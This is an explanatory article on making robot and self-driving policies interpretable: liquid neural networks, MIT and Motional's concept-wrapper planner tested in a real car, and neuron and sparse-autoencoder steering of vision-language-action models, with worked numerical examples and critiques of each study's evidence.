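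Hasani concludes from the maps that the 19-neuron network learned to attend to the horizon, as a lane-keeping network should, while the large convolutional network attended to the roadsides. But in IST Austria's statement, he says the small network focuses on both the curbside and the horizon. Editing the curb or a shadow out of a saved picture would better test what the steering depends on.

### Turning neurons into rules

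In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) developed a way to describe single neurons in words. They run a policy and record a neuron's activation together with facts about the robot, such as how far a car is from the centre of its lane and which way it points. They then fit a decision tree that predicts the activation from these facts. Each path through the tree is a rule. A made-up example is that the activation is 0.8 when the car is more than 20 centimetres right of centre and pointing right.

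A car's exact position may be unknown on the road, so the researchers also train a small classifier to infer the rule from the activation. With the rule above, an activation of 0.78 would produce the report "right of centre and pointing right". If a different rule also predicts 0.8, the report could be wrong.

One measure of readability is how clearly a single neuron stands for each rule. Suppose a rule applies half of the time, so knowing whether it applies is worth one bit of information. If the best neuron supplies 0.7 bits and the next best 0.3, the score is the gap of 0.4, before a correction for rules that tend to apply together. On a simulated lane-following task, a neural circuit policy scored 0.39 and five other small networks scored between 0.14 and 0.20. On a simulated running task, its neurons needed an average of 3.9 rules each, compared with 5.6 to 6.0 for the others. For lane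 following, however, one of the other networks needed slightly fewer rules.

In the running robot, one neuron followed the phases of the gait, and another peaked when the robot was about to trip or flip forward. An engineer could use the second neuron's activity as a warning before a fall.

Wang and colleagues note that their rules cover only one moment at a time and only facts that a person chose in advance. They didn't ask people to use the rules, but relied on an earlier study in which people's response times and satisfaction depended on the size of an explanation. In the driving task, the tree connects the car's position directly to the neuron and skips the convolutional network, so a rule about lane position can be accurate even if the network estimates that position from shadows.

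Other researchers measure readability by how well a neuron's activity correlates with the car's path. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) found that the sparse four-group wiring made the neurons of an ordinary CT-RNN follow the path 1.5 to 2 times more closely. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, connected all 19 neurons to one another and changed the neuron's equation instead. In winter scenes, their preferred design reached an average correlation of 0.77, while several other designs stayed below 0.45.

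Farsang and Grosu calculate this correlation between each neuron and the network's own steering output. A network in which all 19 neurons copied the steering angle would get a perfect score, but an engineer would learn nothing new from reading its neurons.

Researchers have also tried to make larger liquid networks practical. In *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021) addressed the slow step-by-step equation solving that had limited these networks. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) still listed scalable training and reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions among the obstacles to large-scale use.

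### Do readable policies have to perform worse?

Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with readable models is easiest to follow if doing so loses no accuracy. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and said in a 2020 talk that they can even end up more accurate, because people who understand a model can find and fix its mistakes. The driving network is evidence for her view in the control part of one narrow task, where 1,065 parameters did about as well as 24,897.

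Defenders of large models can reply that lane keeping requires a single number, whereas a model such as π0.7 takes instructions in plain language and performs many different tasks. Whether small policies can match large ones on such tasks is partly an empirical question, and recent results for small policies are better than one might expect. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoRP, a policy with 48.9 million parameters. The table shows its success rates on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, here with randomised scenes. The other models' figures come from earlier papers.

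| Model | Parameters | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRP | 0.049 billion | 97.0% | 73.4% |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | 96.9% | 43.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 97.1% | not given |
| Motus, pretrained on video | 8 billion | 97.7% | 87.0% |

So a compact policy can compete on fixed sets of tasks, although the largest model in the table is well ahead on RoboTwin. Chen and colleagues did not run tests with unfamiliar objects or instructions in the open world, which the large models are meant to handle.

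CoRP is small by 2026 standards, but it has 46,000 times as many parameters as the 19-neuron control part, and computing one pass by hand would take at least a year and a half. *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters as "compact". That model succeeded in 1,949 simulated attempts, compared with 1,960 for a version with 2 billion. These results show that many parameters are unnecessary for such tasks, but the remaining 0.8 billion are still too many for anyone to read.

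Chen and colleagues also found that performance depends mostly on how the policy processes images. When they started the image network from random weights instead of pretrained ones, success on LIBERO fell from 97.0% to 78.1%. Freezing the pretrained network, so that it couldn't adapt to the robot's tasks, lowered success by 19.8 percentage points. This is a problem for Lechner and colleagues' approach, which leaves image processing, the part that matters most for performance, unreadable.

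Policies about as small as the 19-neuron control part exist, but for narrow jobs. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports networks of 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes that balance a pole on a cart and fly a quadrotor. At four bytes per parameter, the largest would hold fewer than 2,000 parameters.

*TeNet* (Bighashdel and Luck, 2026) combines a large model with a small one. A language model processes the instruction once, and a second network uses the result to generate a compact policy for that task, which then runs on its own. The policy needs no convolutional network because its input is a short list of measurements, such as positions. An engineer could inspect this policy much more easily than a VLA. But if the robot reached for the wrong object because the language model had misinterpreted the instruction, the engineer could not find that error in the policy's parameters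 alone.

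## A self-driving car that must decide through named concepts

The 32 numbers that describe the road in the 19-neuron driving network have no labels, but a concept-bottleneck model uses numbers with names. People choose a list of properties, called concepts, and label the training examples with them. One layer of the network then has to estimate each concept, and the layers after it can use only these estimates. A detector of this kind for NICO might estimate "yellow", "round" and "pointed ends", then choose between "peach" and "lemon" from those three numbers alone. A person could read the numbers, or correct one and run the rest of the network again.

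Most networks have no such layer, and retraining a large one from scratch to add it is expensive. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to a finished driving network and tested the result, called a Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in a real car. The researchers come from MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, and published the final version in Nature in September 2026.

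CW-Net extends the group's earlier prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net), designed for networks trained by trial and error. PW-Net compares the current situation with particular examples, called prototypes, so its explanations point to one similar earlier scene. CW-Net instead uses types of scene, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist".

### How the original planner chooses a path

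The car has separate modules for perception, planning and control, so it is not an end-to-end robot. The perception module turns sensor data into a description of the scene, including the other road users, the map and the route. The planner, a neural network, uses this description to produce a trajectory, and the control module makes the car follow it.

With s for the scene description, the planner computes

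h = H(s)

τ₁, …, τₖ = G(s)

zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ)

rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

The scene encoder H turns the description into a row of numbers. G generates k candidate trajectories, which might include driving on, slowing down and moving to one side. E combines the scene with each candidate separately to produce a new row of numbers. The reward layer R turns each new row into a single number, the candidate's reward, and the planner chooses the candidate with the highest reward.

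The reward measures how closely a candidate resembles human driving. Kenny and colleagues trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that searches for rewards under which the recorded behaviour is the best choice. Stopping behind a stationary lorry, for example, gets a high reward because the experts stopped there, not because anyone wrote a rule for it.

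If the car brakes, an engineer can already look up the rewards this planner gave to braking and to driving on, say 2.4 and 1.3. NICO's grasping network provides no such record of a rejected alternative. But the planner computes both rewards from rows of unnamed numbers, and the engineer can't tell from the record why braking had the higher reward.

### Adding the concept layer

CW-Net removes the reward layer R and puts two new layers in its place:

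cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The concept classifier C gives each candidate a value between 0 and 1 for every concept on the list. The new reward layer R′ calculates the candidate's reward from these values alone. As before, the planner chooses the candidate with the highest reward.

Here is an invented example with two candidates and three concepts. Each concept gets its own value, so the values need not add up to 1. The new reward layer is a weighted sum.

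| Concept | Weight | Value for driving on | Value for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Close to another vehicle | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Close to cyclist | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward | | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Driving on scores (2 × 0.3) + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1 and braking scores (2 × 0.8) + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.0, so the car brakes. The stopped-vehicle concept adds 1.0 to braking's lead and closeness to another vehicle subtracts 0.1, while the cyclist concept makes no difference. An engineer can also calculate that the car would have driven on if the stopped-vehicle value for braking had been below 0.35.

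The two candidates get different values for the same scene because the classifier receives the scene and the trajectory together. In the example, braking gets 0.8 because people in the training recordings usually braked when they approached a stopped vehicle, so the scene with a braking trajectory looks more like those recordings than the scene with the car driving on.

These differences between candidates decide what the car does. If the stopped-vehicle value were 0.8 for both, driving on would have a reward of 2.1 and braking 2.0, so the car would drive on with "Approaching stopped vehicle" at 80%. The test car's dashboard showed the concept values only for the chosen trajectory. To know why the car braked instead of driving on, a driver would also need the values for driving on, which CW-Net calculates.

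Kenny and colleagues trained the two new layers together and kept H, G and E fixed. The classifier learned to match the scenes' labels, and the reward layer learned to favour the trajectory that the original planner would have chosen. For the reward layer they used cross-entropy, a loss that in its usual form first turns the rewards into probabilities. Rewards of 1.1 for driving on and 2.0 for braking become probabilities of 29% and 71%. If the original planner braked, the loss is −ln 0.71 = 0.34, and if it drove on, the loss is −ln 0.29 = 1.24.

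CW-Net therefore learns to copy the original planner, including its mistakes. This helps an engineer who wants to understand those mistakes, but a copy can make the same choice for a different reason. The concept values describe how CW-Net, which drives the car, made its choice. They are weaker evidence about the reward layer that CW-Net replaced.

### Driving scores and concept errors

The researchers first compared both planners on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving for testing planners, using simulations in which the car's movements affect what happens next. The original planner did about as well as the best entries in a nuPlan competition, though somewhat worse when starting from a standstill. With CW-Net, every driving score stayed within 1% of the original. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, also gives a difference of less than 1% in *Inside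 the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026).

The classifier did much worse at its own task. On scenes that it had not trained on, the 2024 preprint reports these averages over the concepts:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of the classifier's answers that were right | 54% |
| Precision | Share of reported concepts that were really present | 23% |
| Recall | Share of concepts present that the classifier reported | 77% |
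| F1 | Combined score for precision and recall, at most 1 | 0.31 |

For a concept present in 100 scenes, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77% would mean 77 correct reports and about 258 false ones. A driver who believed every report would be wrong about three times out of four.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the classifier for the Nature version on 130 million examples with several labelled concepts in each scene, and this large dataset made the classifier accurate in a wide range of settings. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the paper's supplementary results still contain classification errors.

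Oddly, the planner can drive like the original even though the concepts it chooses by are so often wrong. This is perhaps partly because the reward layer uses the exact concept values, whereas precision and recall count only whether the classifier reported a concept. A value of 0.6 can be a false report and still be lower than the value in a scene where the concept is present. The concept values may also contain information not covered by their names.

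### Parked vehicles, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues then installed CW-Net in one of Motional's cars and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver drove between tests, switched on self-driving at the start of each and took over if the car became unsafe. An engineer and a researcher rode along. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept values as percentages.

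In one series of tests, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the value for the concept "Close to another vehicle" was high, and vehicles were parked beside the car. After the driver steered away from them by hand and switched self-driving back on, the concept's value fell and the car began to move.

The researchers also fitted a line relating the concept's value to the car's speed across their tests. In this case, the value at which the line reached zero speed accurately predicted when the car stopped and started.

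This is a good example of an explanation suggesting something to try, but as evidence about the cause it has two weaknesses. First, steering away from the parked vehicles may have also changed the car's position relative to the zone. Leaving the car in place and moving the vehicles would have been a cleaner test. Second, the researchers used a variant of CW-Net for this event, in which the concept classifier runs alongside the original reward layer instead of feeding a new one. The decision therefore wasn't computed from the concepts, and the explanation was post-hoc.

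At another spot, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone and repeated the test, and the car stopped in the same place.

To compare the two runs, they stretched the recordings in time to line them up, then calculated the distance between the curves. The distance was 1.12 for the concept's value and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events, so the runs with and without the cone were almost identical.

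Kenny and colleagues say that the planner hallucinated a stopped vehicle, and that the explanation was faithful because it described the planner's actual mistake. The experiment rules out the cone as the cause of the braking, but it doesn't by itself establish that the stopped-vehicle concept was the cause, since the reward layer also received the other concepts. An engineer could test this by replaying the saved moment with the stopped-vehicle value held low for every candidate and checking whether the planner still chose to stop.

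Even without that test, the driver could learn something useful. Anyone in the car could see that the road was empty while the value for "Approaching stopped vehicle" was high, which is a contradiction.

In the tests with a cyclist, by contrast, the car behaved well but the concept values did not match the situation. The cyclist crossed in front of the car, swayed or stood still. The driver approached at any speed that felt safe and then switched on self-driving, and the approach speed determined how fast the car drove itself. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, but the value for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Over several runs the driver noticed this, became more careful, and began to switch on self-driving from a standstill closer to the cyclist instead of taking a running start from far back.

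A later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit them. A separate rule-based safety system overruled the planner and braked.

The value below 1% gave the driver a reason to be suspicious, but the engineers found the faulty configuration afterwards, so MIT News is too generous in writing that the explanations revealed it. The low value could also have meant that the classifier failed to recognise a cyclist whom the planner was taking into account in some other way, for example as another vehicle. The preprint is not quite consistent about the cause. Besides the missing input, it suggests that the loss function may have been unsuitable or that there may have been too few cyclists in the training scenes, although more scenes would hardly have helped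 a planner whose input left the cyclists out.

Still, this event is the best argument for CW-Net. Watching the car could not have exposed the problem, because the car stops whether the planner takes cyclists into account or a backup system brakes at the last moment.

### How much of the decision passes through the concepts

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the reward layer has no input other than the concepts. MIT News quotes Kenny as saying this provides "certain guarantees around the explanations". Tomov goes further, writing that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, whereas explanations in ordinary language may be easy to understand but inaccurate.

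The cyclist tests contradict Tomov's version. The car braked without any concept triggering it, and CW-Net could not show why, because the rule-based backup system acts after the planner. A complete explanation would have to name the component that produced the action, and the car would need to record when the backup system overrides the planner.

The concepts also don't influence which trajectories the planner considers, so the guarantee covers only the choice among them. The generator G produces the candidates directly from the scene, before the classifier runs. If every candidate involved braking, the car would brake whatever the concept values were.

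Even for that choice, later layers can use information that a concept's value carries but its name doesn't describe. This is called concept leakage. Suppose the classifier gives "Close to another vehicle" a value of 0.70 for trajectories that stay in the lane and 0.74 for trajectories that drift over the line. On a dashboard, both look like a car that is fairly close to another vehicle. But if the reward layer has a weight of −50 for this concept, the 0.04 difference lowers the reward for drifting by 2, as much as the whole reward for braking in the earlier example. The car would stay in its lane because of the line, but its explanation would be only about other vehicles.

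When two layers train together, the error in copying the original planner normally adjusts the classifier too. This can push the classifier to pass on any information that helps predict the planner's choice, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

CW-Net could hardly work if its concept values carried no information beyond the labels. The labels describe types of scene, but the planner has to choose between trajectories in the same scene. If the three concepts could only be 0 or 1, the reward layer could give at most eight different rewards. Gentle and hard braking behind a stopped lorry would both count as approaching a stopped vehicle, so the planner could not prefer one. It can choose between them only because their concept values differ slightly, and those differences reflect how well each trajectory fits the scene. The 80% on the dashboard is therefore not simply the probability that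 there is a stopped vehicle ahead.

An engineer could measure how much the planner relies on such details by rounding every concept value to the nearest tenth and rerunning the simulations. In the lane example, 0.70 and 0.74 would both become 0.7, and the preference for staying in the lane would disappear. If driving scores across the benchmark hardly changed, the coarse values that a person can read would account for most of the decisions. If the scores fell sharply, the planner would depend more on the small differences lost in rounding than on those coarse values.

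A concept's value might reflect the trajectory more than the scene, because the classifier receives the candidate trajectory as part of its input. Kenny and colleagues found that the car tended to slow down when the value for "Approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 0.5, and they describe the concept as a powerful predictor of braking. But a unit that responded to any braking trajectory, with or without a vehicle, would predict braking just as well, and using it to explain the braking would be circular.

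This is easier to test on a planner than on NICO's grasping network, because the planner takes in a description of objects rather than a picture. An engineer can delete the stopped vehicle from a saved scene, keep the trajectory the same and compare the concept's value before and after. A large drop would show that the unit responds to the vehicle.

Even if the unit passes, its activity still needs explaining. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles those labelled "Approaching stopped vehicle" but not why. In the cone case, nobody in the car could tell from the percentages whether the planner was reacting to the shape of the road, a feature of the map or something else. The researchers suggest combining CW-Net's types of scene with PW-Net's prototypes. The driver would then see the type, and an engineer could look up the training scene that the current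 one most resembled. That resemblance would still not be a cause, but the engineer could compare the two scenes.

The explanation can also give only reasons that are on the list of concepts. If the car slowed down for a dog and the list had no concept for animals, the dog could affect the choice only by changing the values of other concepts, such as vehicles or cyclists, and the explanation would name those instead. The researchers hope to cover more concepts, but someone has to think of each one and label examples of it. Methods that search a trained network for features without labels don't require this.

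### Testing whether people understand the car better

A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, such as the driver's belief that the car stopped because of the cone. In the preprint's online study, 120 people went through simulations of the three events from the driver's position. One group received CW-Net's explanations, and a control group received generic ones so that both had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken idea.

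Average agreement was 3.37 (SD 1.63) with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 (SD 0.89) with the generic ones, a large difference of about one and a half standard deviations.

This is weak evidence that the explanations improve understanding. People who read that the car detected a stopped vehicle will be less likely to blame the cone, but a false explanation that sounded sensible would probably have had the same effect. The study also used only events in which the driver had been wrong, so it could not show how often wrong concept values would lead people to give up a correct idea.

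The Nature version reports different studies. They test whether people can predict what the car will do, which is a better question. According to The Rundown, nine experts from Motional and 30 other people took part in one online study. In another, the researchers compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed the answers of 99 participants who passed attention checks. The concepts improved predictions, including during surprising events. Speed and steering are a fairer comparison than a generic explanation, because they also help people anticipate a car's next movement.

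The 99 participants saw recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, whereas the preprint describes tests only on closed sites. But a person was driving the car in these recordings, so the planner's choices did not control it. The study can show that named concepts help people follow a traffic situation and anticipate what comes next. It provides less evidence about whether people would understand a planner that was in control. That evidence comes mostly from the track, where a few striking events changed a safety driver's mind. The Rundown points out that no one has shown that the explanations reduce crashes.

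The researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited range of scenarios and with one type of planner. That planner was an earlier experimental version with what Tomov calls "notable gaps". It had no input for cyclists, for example, so there were plenty of faults for an explanation method to reveal. A more mature planner would make fewer errors, and those errors might be harder to name. The driver would also have to watch the percentages for much longer before one of them mattered.

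According to the project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and the display in a production car must not distract them. On the track, the driver took several runs to react to the low value for cyclists, even with no other traffic. A driver meeting a cyclist at a junction would need to react the first time.

The car could do some of this monitoring itself, since it has both the list of detected objects and the concept values. It could warn the driver only when its perception system detects a nearby cyclist but the planner's cyclist concept stays close to zero, as happened on the track. At the average recall reported in the preprint, however, the concept would be missing for nearly one cyclist in four, and drivers might soon start to ignore such frequent warnings.

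## Searching robot models for internal features that people can name

CW-Net depends on a list of concepts that people chose in advance. A trained VLA has no such list, but its activations may already contain quantities that match ordinary words, such as "slow" or "gripper above the bowl". The two main ways to search for them are to translate single neurons into words through the model's own vocabulary and to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the activations into features.

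Suppose researchers find a feature and name it "slow". The feature is readable if it is active when the robot moves slowly, and steerable if increasing its activation makes the robot slower. A person who asks why the robot just slowed down wants to know the cause, and neither property shows that this feature was the cause. The robot may have slowed down for another reason, such as an obstacle that a different feature represents.

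### Reading neurons through the vocabulary

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the feed-forward layers of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. A transformer has many such layers. With x for the incoming activations, each one computes

FFN(x) = f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + fₘ(x)·wₘ

The activation of neuron i, fᵢ(x), depends on the input. Its value vector, the row wᵢ, stays fixed after training. The neuron therefore always pushes the model in the same direction, by an amount that varies with the input.

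To produce an output, the model compares its final activations with a stored row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. A token is a word, part of a word or, in these VLAs, a code for a movement. Häon and colleagues make the same comparison with a single value vector in place of the final activations. If the value vector is (1, 2) and the rows are (1, 1) for "slow" and (−1, 0) for "fast", multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 for "slow" and −1 for "fast". This neuron therefore pushes the output towards "slow".

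For one neuron in the robot model, the highest-scoring tokens include "tough", "strength" and "strongest", while for another they are fragments such as "maneu" and "shenan", with no common theme. Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer and looked for a pattern shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. They found patterns about as often after robot training as before it, even though robot training rewards the model only for movement codes.

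Four tokens out of 30 is a lenient standard, and even the neurons they chose for experiments have mixed meanings. One "low" neuron has both "low" and "high" among its top tokens. To find "slow" neurons, they searched for "slow" and "safe", and three of the six they picked are about safety.

### Setting neurons while the robot runs

To steer the robot, Häon and colleagues replace the activations of a few chosen neurons with a fixed number. If a neuron's activation would have been 0.3, they might set it to 10, so the neuron adds 10w instead of 0.3w. The rest of the model runs as usual.

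In simulation, the study set the values of 10 or 20 neurons at a time in OpenVLA, on ten long tasks. The gripper moved 28% farther on average with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones. "Up" neurons from the later half of the layers moved the gripper about 12 times as far as those from the earlier half.

They then fine-tuned π0-FAST for a real arm, on recordings in which people had varied the height or speed without labelling it. Setting six "low" neurons to 10 produced the lowest paths as the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, and setting six "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements in a task with a toy seal. Setting the "high" and "fast" neurons hardly changed anything. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than setting the neurons, and setting random neurons had almost none.

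The height test used ten complete runs per setting. But in the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered model's movements, and so never made a slow run, while a computer calculated what the steered model would have commanded at each moment.

These experiments show that some neurons can be translated into words and that "low" and "slow" neurons can be used to steer the robot. Häon and colleagues did not check whether the "slow" neurons are active when the robot moves slowly without anyone manipulating them. A robot therefore couldn't rely on these neurons to report its speed, let alone explain it.

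In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to use the method for another purpose, steering a real arm by colour. They picked neurons for "red" and "yellow" in π0.5 and told the arm to approach some chips. The neurons did not reliably draw the arm to chips of the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

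### Why labels from text fit movements poorly

In a language model, researchers can name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or by checking which words it makes more likely. They can also change the feature and read the new text. Jin and colleagues argue that neither step works well for a VLA. A movement command is a set of numbers for an arm, so translating a feature into vocabulary may give a word unrelated to its effect on the arm. A changed command is also hard to interpret by itself. The gripper may move two millimetres to the left because of noise or because the robot has begun to reach for another object, and researchers must run the task to find out.

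Häon and colleagues could compare neurons with a vocabulary because their models output tokens. The action expert in π0.5 generates continuous movements, so it has no vocabulary to compare its neurons with. Superposition also makes single neurons hard to name, which is why other researchers use sparse autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes activations h from one layer of the VLA and computes

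z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line gives every feature a value and sets all but the k largest to zero. The second line adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the original activations. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Instead of fixing k, some SAEs add a penalty to the error that grows with the sum of the feature values.

Here is an invented layer with two activations, h = (3.5, 4), and an SAE with four features. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same directions and have no biases.

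| Feature | Direction | Value before the rule | Value after keeping one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.4 | 0 |

Feature 3 has a value of (0.6 × 3.5) + (0.8 × 4) = 5.3. The rebuilt activations are 5.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.18, 4.24), with a squared error of 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. Features 1 and 2 together would have rebuilt h exactly, but feature 3 comes close on its own. If feature 3 is active exactly when the gripper is above a bowl, people can name it "gripper above a bowl."

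In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They write on the project page that no theory guarantees that each feature will match one human concept, so researchers have to check each case.

Quantities such as the gripper's position are particularly hard to capture in a single feature, because they vary continuously in several dimensions. An SAE may split them among many features, each covering a small part of the range. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) therefore replaces each single direction with a block of several. A block of three, for example, can represent a whole position. To redirect a robot to another object through the noun in its instruction, the method needed an average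 of 2.15 blocks, compared with 3.5 ordinary features. When the researchers edited the visual activations instead, ordinary features reproduced more of the intended change than blocks did (97% against 85%), but the edit required more features than blocks.

An SAE's reconstruction can also leave out information the robot needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at a middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction, success fell from 68% to zero, even though the reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the activations' variation. OpenVLA selects each movement from a set of coarse steps, so a small error can make it select the wrong one. The robot often stopped moving, and because its camera image then stayed the same, it never recovered. With the replacement at the last layer instead, OpenVLA still succeeded in 35% of attempts. For π0.5, the same replacement left success above 95%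 at every layer tested.

### Tying features to events in a movement

Jin and colleagues look for meaning in the robot's path instead of in words. Their program approximates the gripper's path with straight lines, using the fewest points that keep the lines close to the path. These points tend to fall where something happens, such as a grasp or a release. The program then groups points from different runs of a task that are similar in camera images, robot state and time, and keeps the groups that occur in at least half of the runs.

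It then compares each feature's activity in the five steps before and after an event with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. A feature that rises from 0 to 4 as the gripper closes matches the step up. A feature that stays at 4 throughout scores zero, because the method subtracts the average first.

To test the highest-scoring features, Jin and colleagues remove one at a time while the robot works. With dᵢ for the feature's direction, the edited activations are

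h′ = h + (α − 1)·zᵢ·dᵢ

Setting α to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 1.5 increases it by half. In the small example, removing feature 3 leaves (3.5, 4) − (3.18, 4.24) = (0.32, −0.24). If a feature is inactive, the edit does nothing, whereas Häon and colleagues' method sets a neuron to its new value whatever the input.

The table shows average success on simulated LIBERO tasks after removing a single feature. It compares features tied to events, features that are very active throughout a task, and random features.

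| Where the feature was removed | Nothing removed | Tied to events | Very active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, image-and-language network, layer 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert, last layer | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, selecting features by their ties to events finds ones that matter to the task. In the action expert, however, removing any very active feature ruins the task, so the failure reveals little about what that feature means. The OpenVLA features also do not seem specific to one task. When Jin and colleagues removed them on the task they came from, success fell by 17.8 percentage points, and on a different task it fell by 17.3.

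The directions an SAE finds may not be special either. In another test on the action expert, weakening the selected feature lowered success from 99% to 77%. A change of the same size along a direction from principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, lowered success to 79.5%, and a change along a random direction lowered it to 89%.

Smaller edits can change how a robot does a task without making it fail. Raising one action-expert feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher, and raising a different feature in another task made it lift the bowl 6.1 centimetres higher. All 50 attempts succeeded. However, the second feature came from the random sample and was not chosen for its link to an event.

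Jin and colleagues weakened features in π0.5 while it moved a real robot arm toward chips of a named colour. Stronger suppression at the action expert's last layer left the gripper farther from those chips, while results from earlier layers were noisier. They kept the edits small because strong ones can make the arm move violently, and they did not achieve reliable control over which colour the arm approached.

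The study shows that single features can change movements. A vision-language model wrote short descriptions of the events, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the features themselves still have no clear meaning. They also say that removing a feature, as they did, does not prove that it alone produces the behaviour assigned to it.

### Features for hovering and carrying

Swann and colleagues start with the features and look for patterns in the recordings that activate them. They average the activations of all tokens (image patches and words) at each moment. Jin and colleagues instead treat each token separately, which Grant and colleagues found essential for keeping movements accurate.

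Swann and colleagues could match 95 of 120 sampled features by hand to an event or a visible state. But most features were specific to particular scenes or recordings. An automatic classifier labelled 98% of features in one layer of π0.5 as memorised when the model had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, and 95% when it had been fine-tuned on the more varied DROID recordings. These shares are probably too high. One feature was active whenever the robot grasped a lid, whatever the lid or the room, but the classifier labelled it as memorised, apparently because few recordings contained lids.

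Two general features strongly affected the robot's behavior when Swann and colleagues amplified them in simulation. One is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. When they added a large amount of this feature, the robot went to the object and hovered there without picking it up. The other is active while the robot carries something to its destination. When they raised this feature, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

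People can interpret these two features and use them to steer the robot. But Swann and colleagues also found many features with a clear meaning that had weak or unpredictable effects on movement, so a feature that people can name won't necessarily let them control the robot.

Their hovering and carrying features come from layer 5 of π0.5's image-and-language network, where Jin and colleagues found that removing single features hardly mattered. The two studies used different SAEs and features, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that adding a lot of a feature can force a behaviour even if the robot barely relies on that feature in normal operation, so successful steering is weak evidence about why an unsteered robot hovered.

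### Starting with the quantity to report

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the naming problem by choosing the quantity first. They collect labelled examples and fit an observer, a straight-line formula that estimates the quantity from the averaged activations x of one layer:

estimate = w·x + b

If the estimate is outside a chosen range, a controller makes the smallest change to the activations that brings it back:

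u = (limit − estimate)·w / ‖w‖²

With w = (0.3, 0.4), an estimated lift of 15 centimetres and a limit of 10 centimetres, the change is (−0.05 / 0.25) × (0.3, 0.4) = (−0.06, −0.08). This lowers the estimate by exactly 5 centimetres, but the robot's real lift may change by a different amount.

In four VLAs, observers accounted for 81% to 100% of the variation in the gripper's current position, but were less accurate for the next movement. Buurmeijer and colleagues then steered π0.5 towards preferred behaviours and compared their method with rewording the instruction and with using Häon and colleagues' neurons. The bottle figures come from 100 simulated runs per method, and the others from 50 runs on a real arm.

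| Preferred behaviour | Unchanged | Reworded instruction | Neurons chosen by words | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
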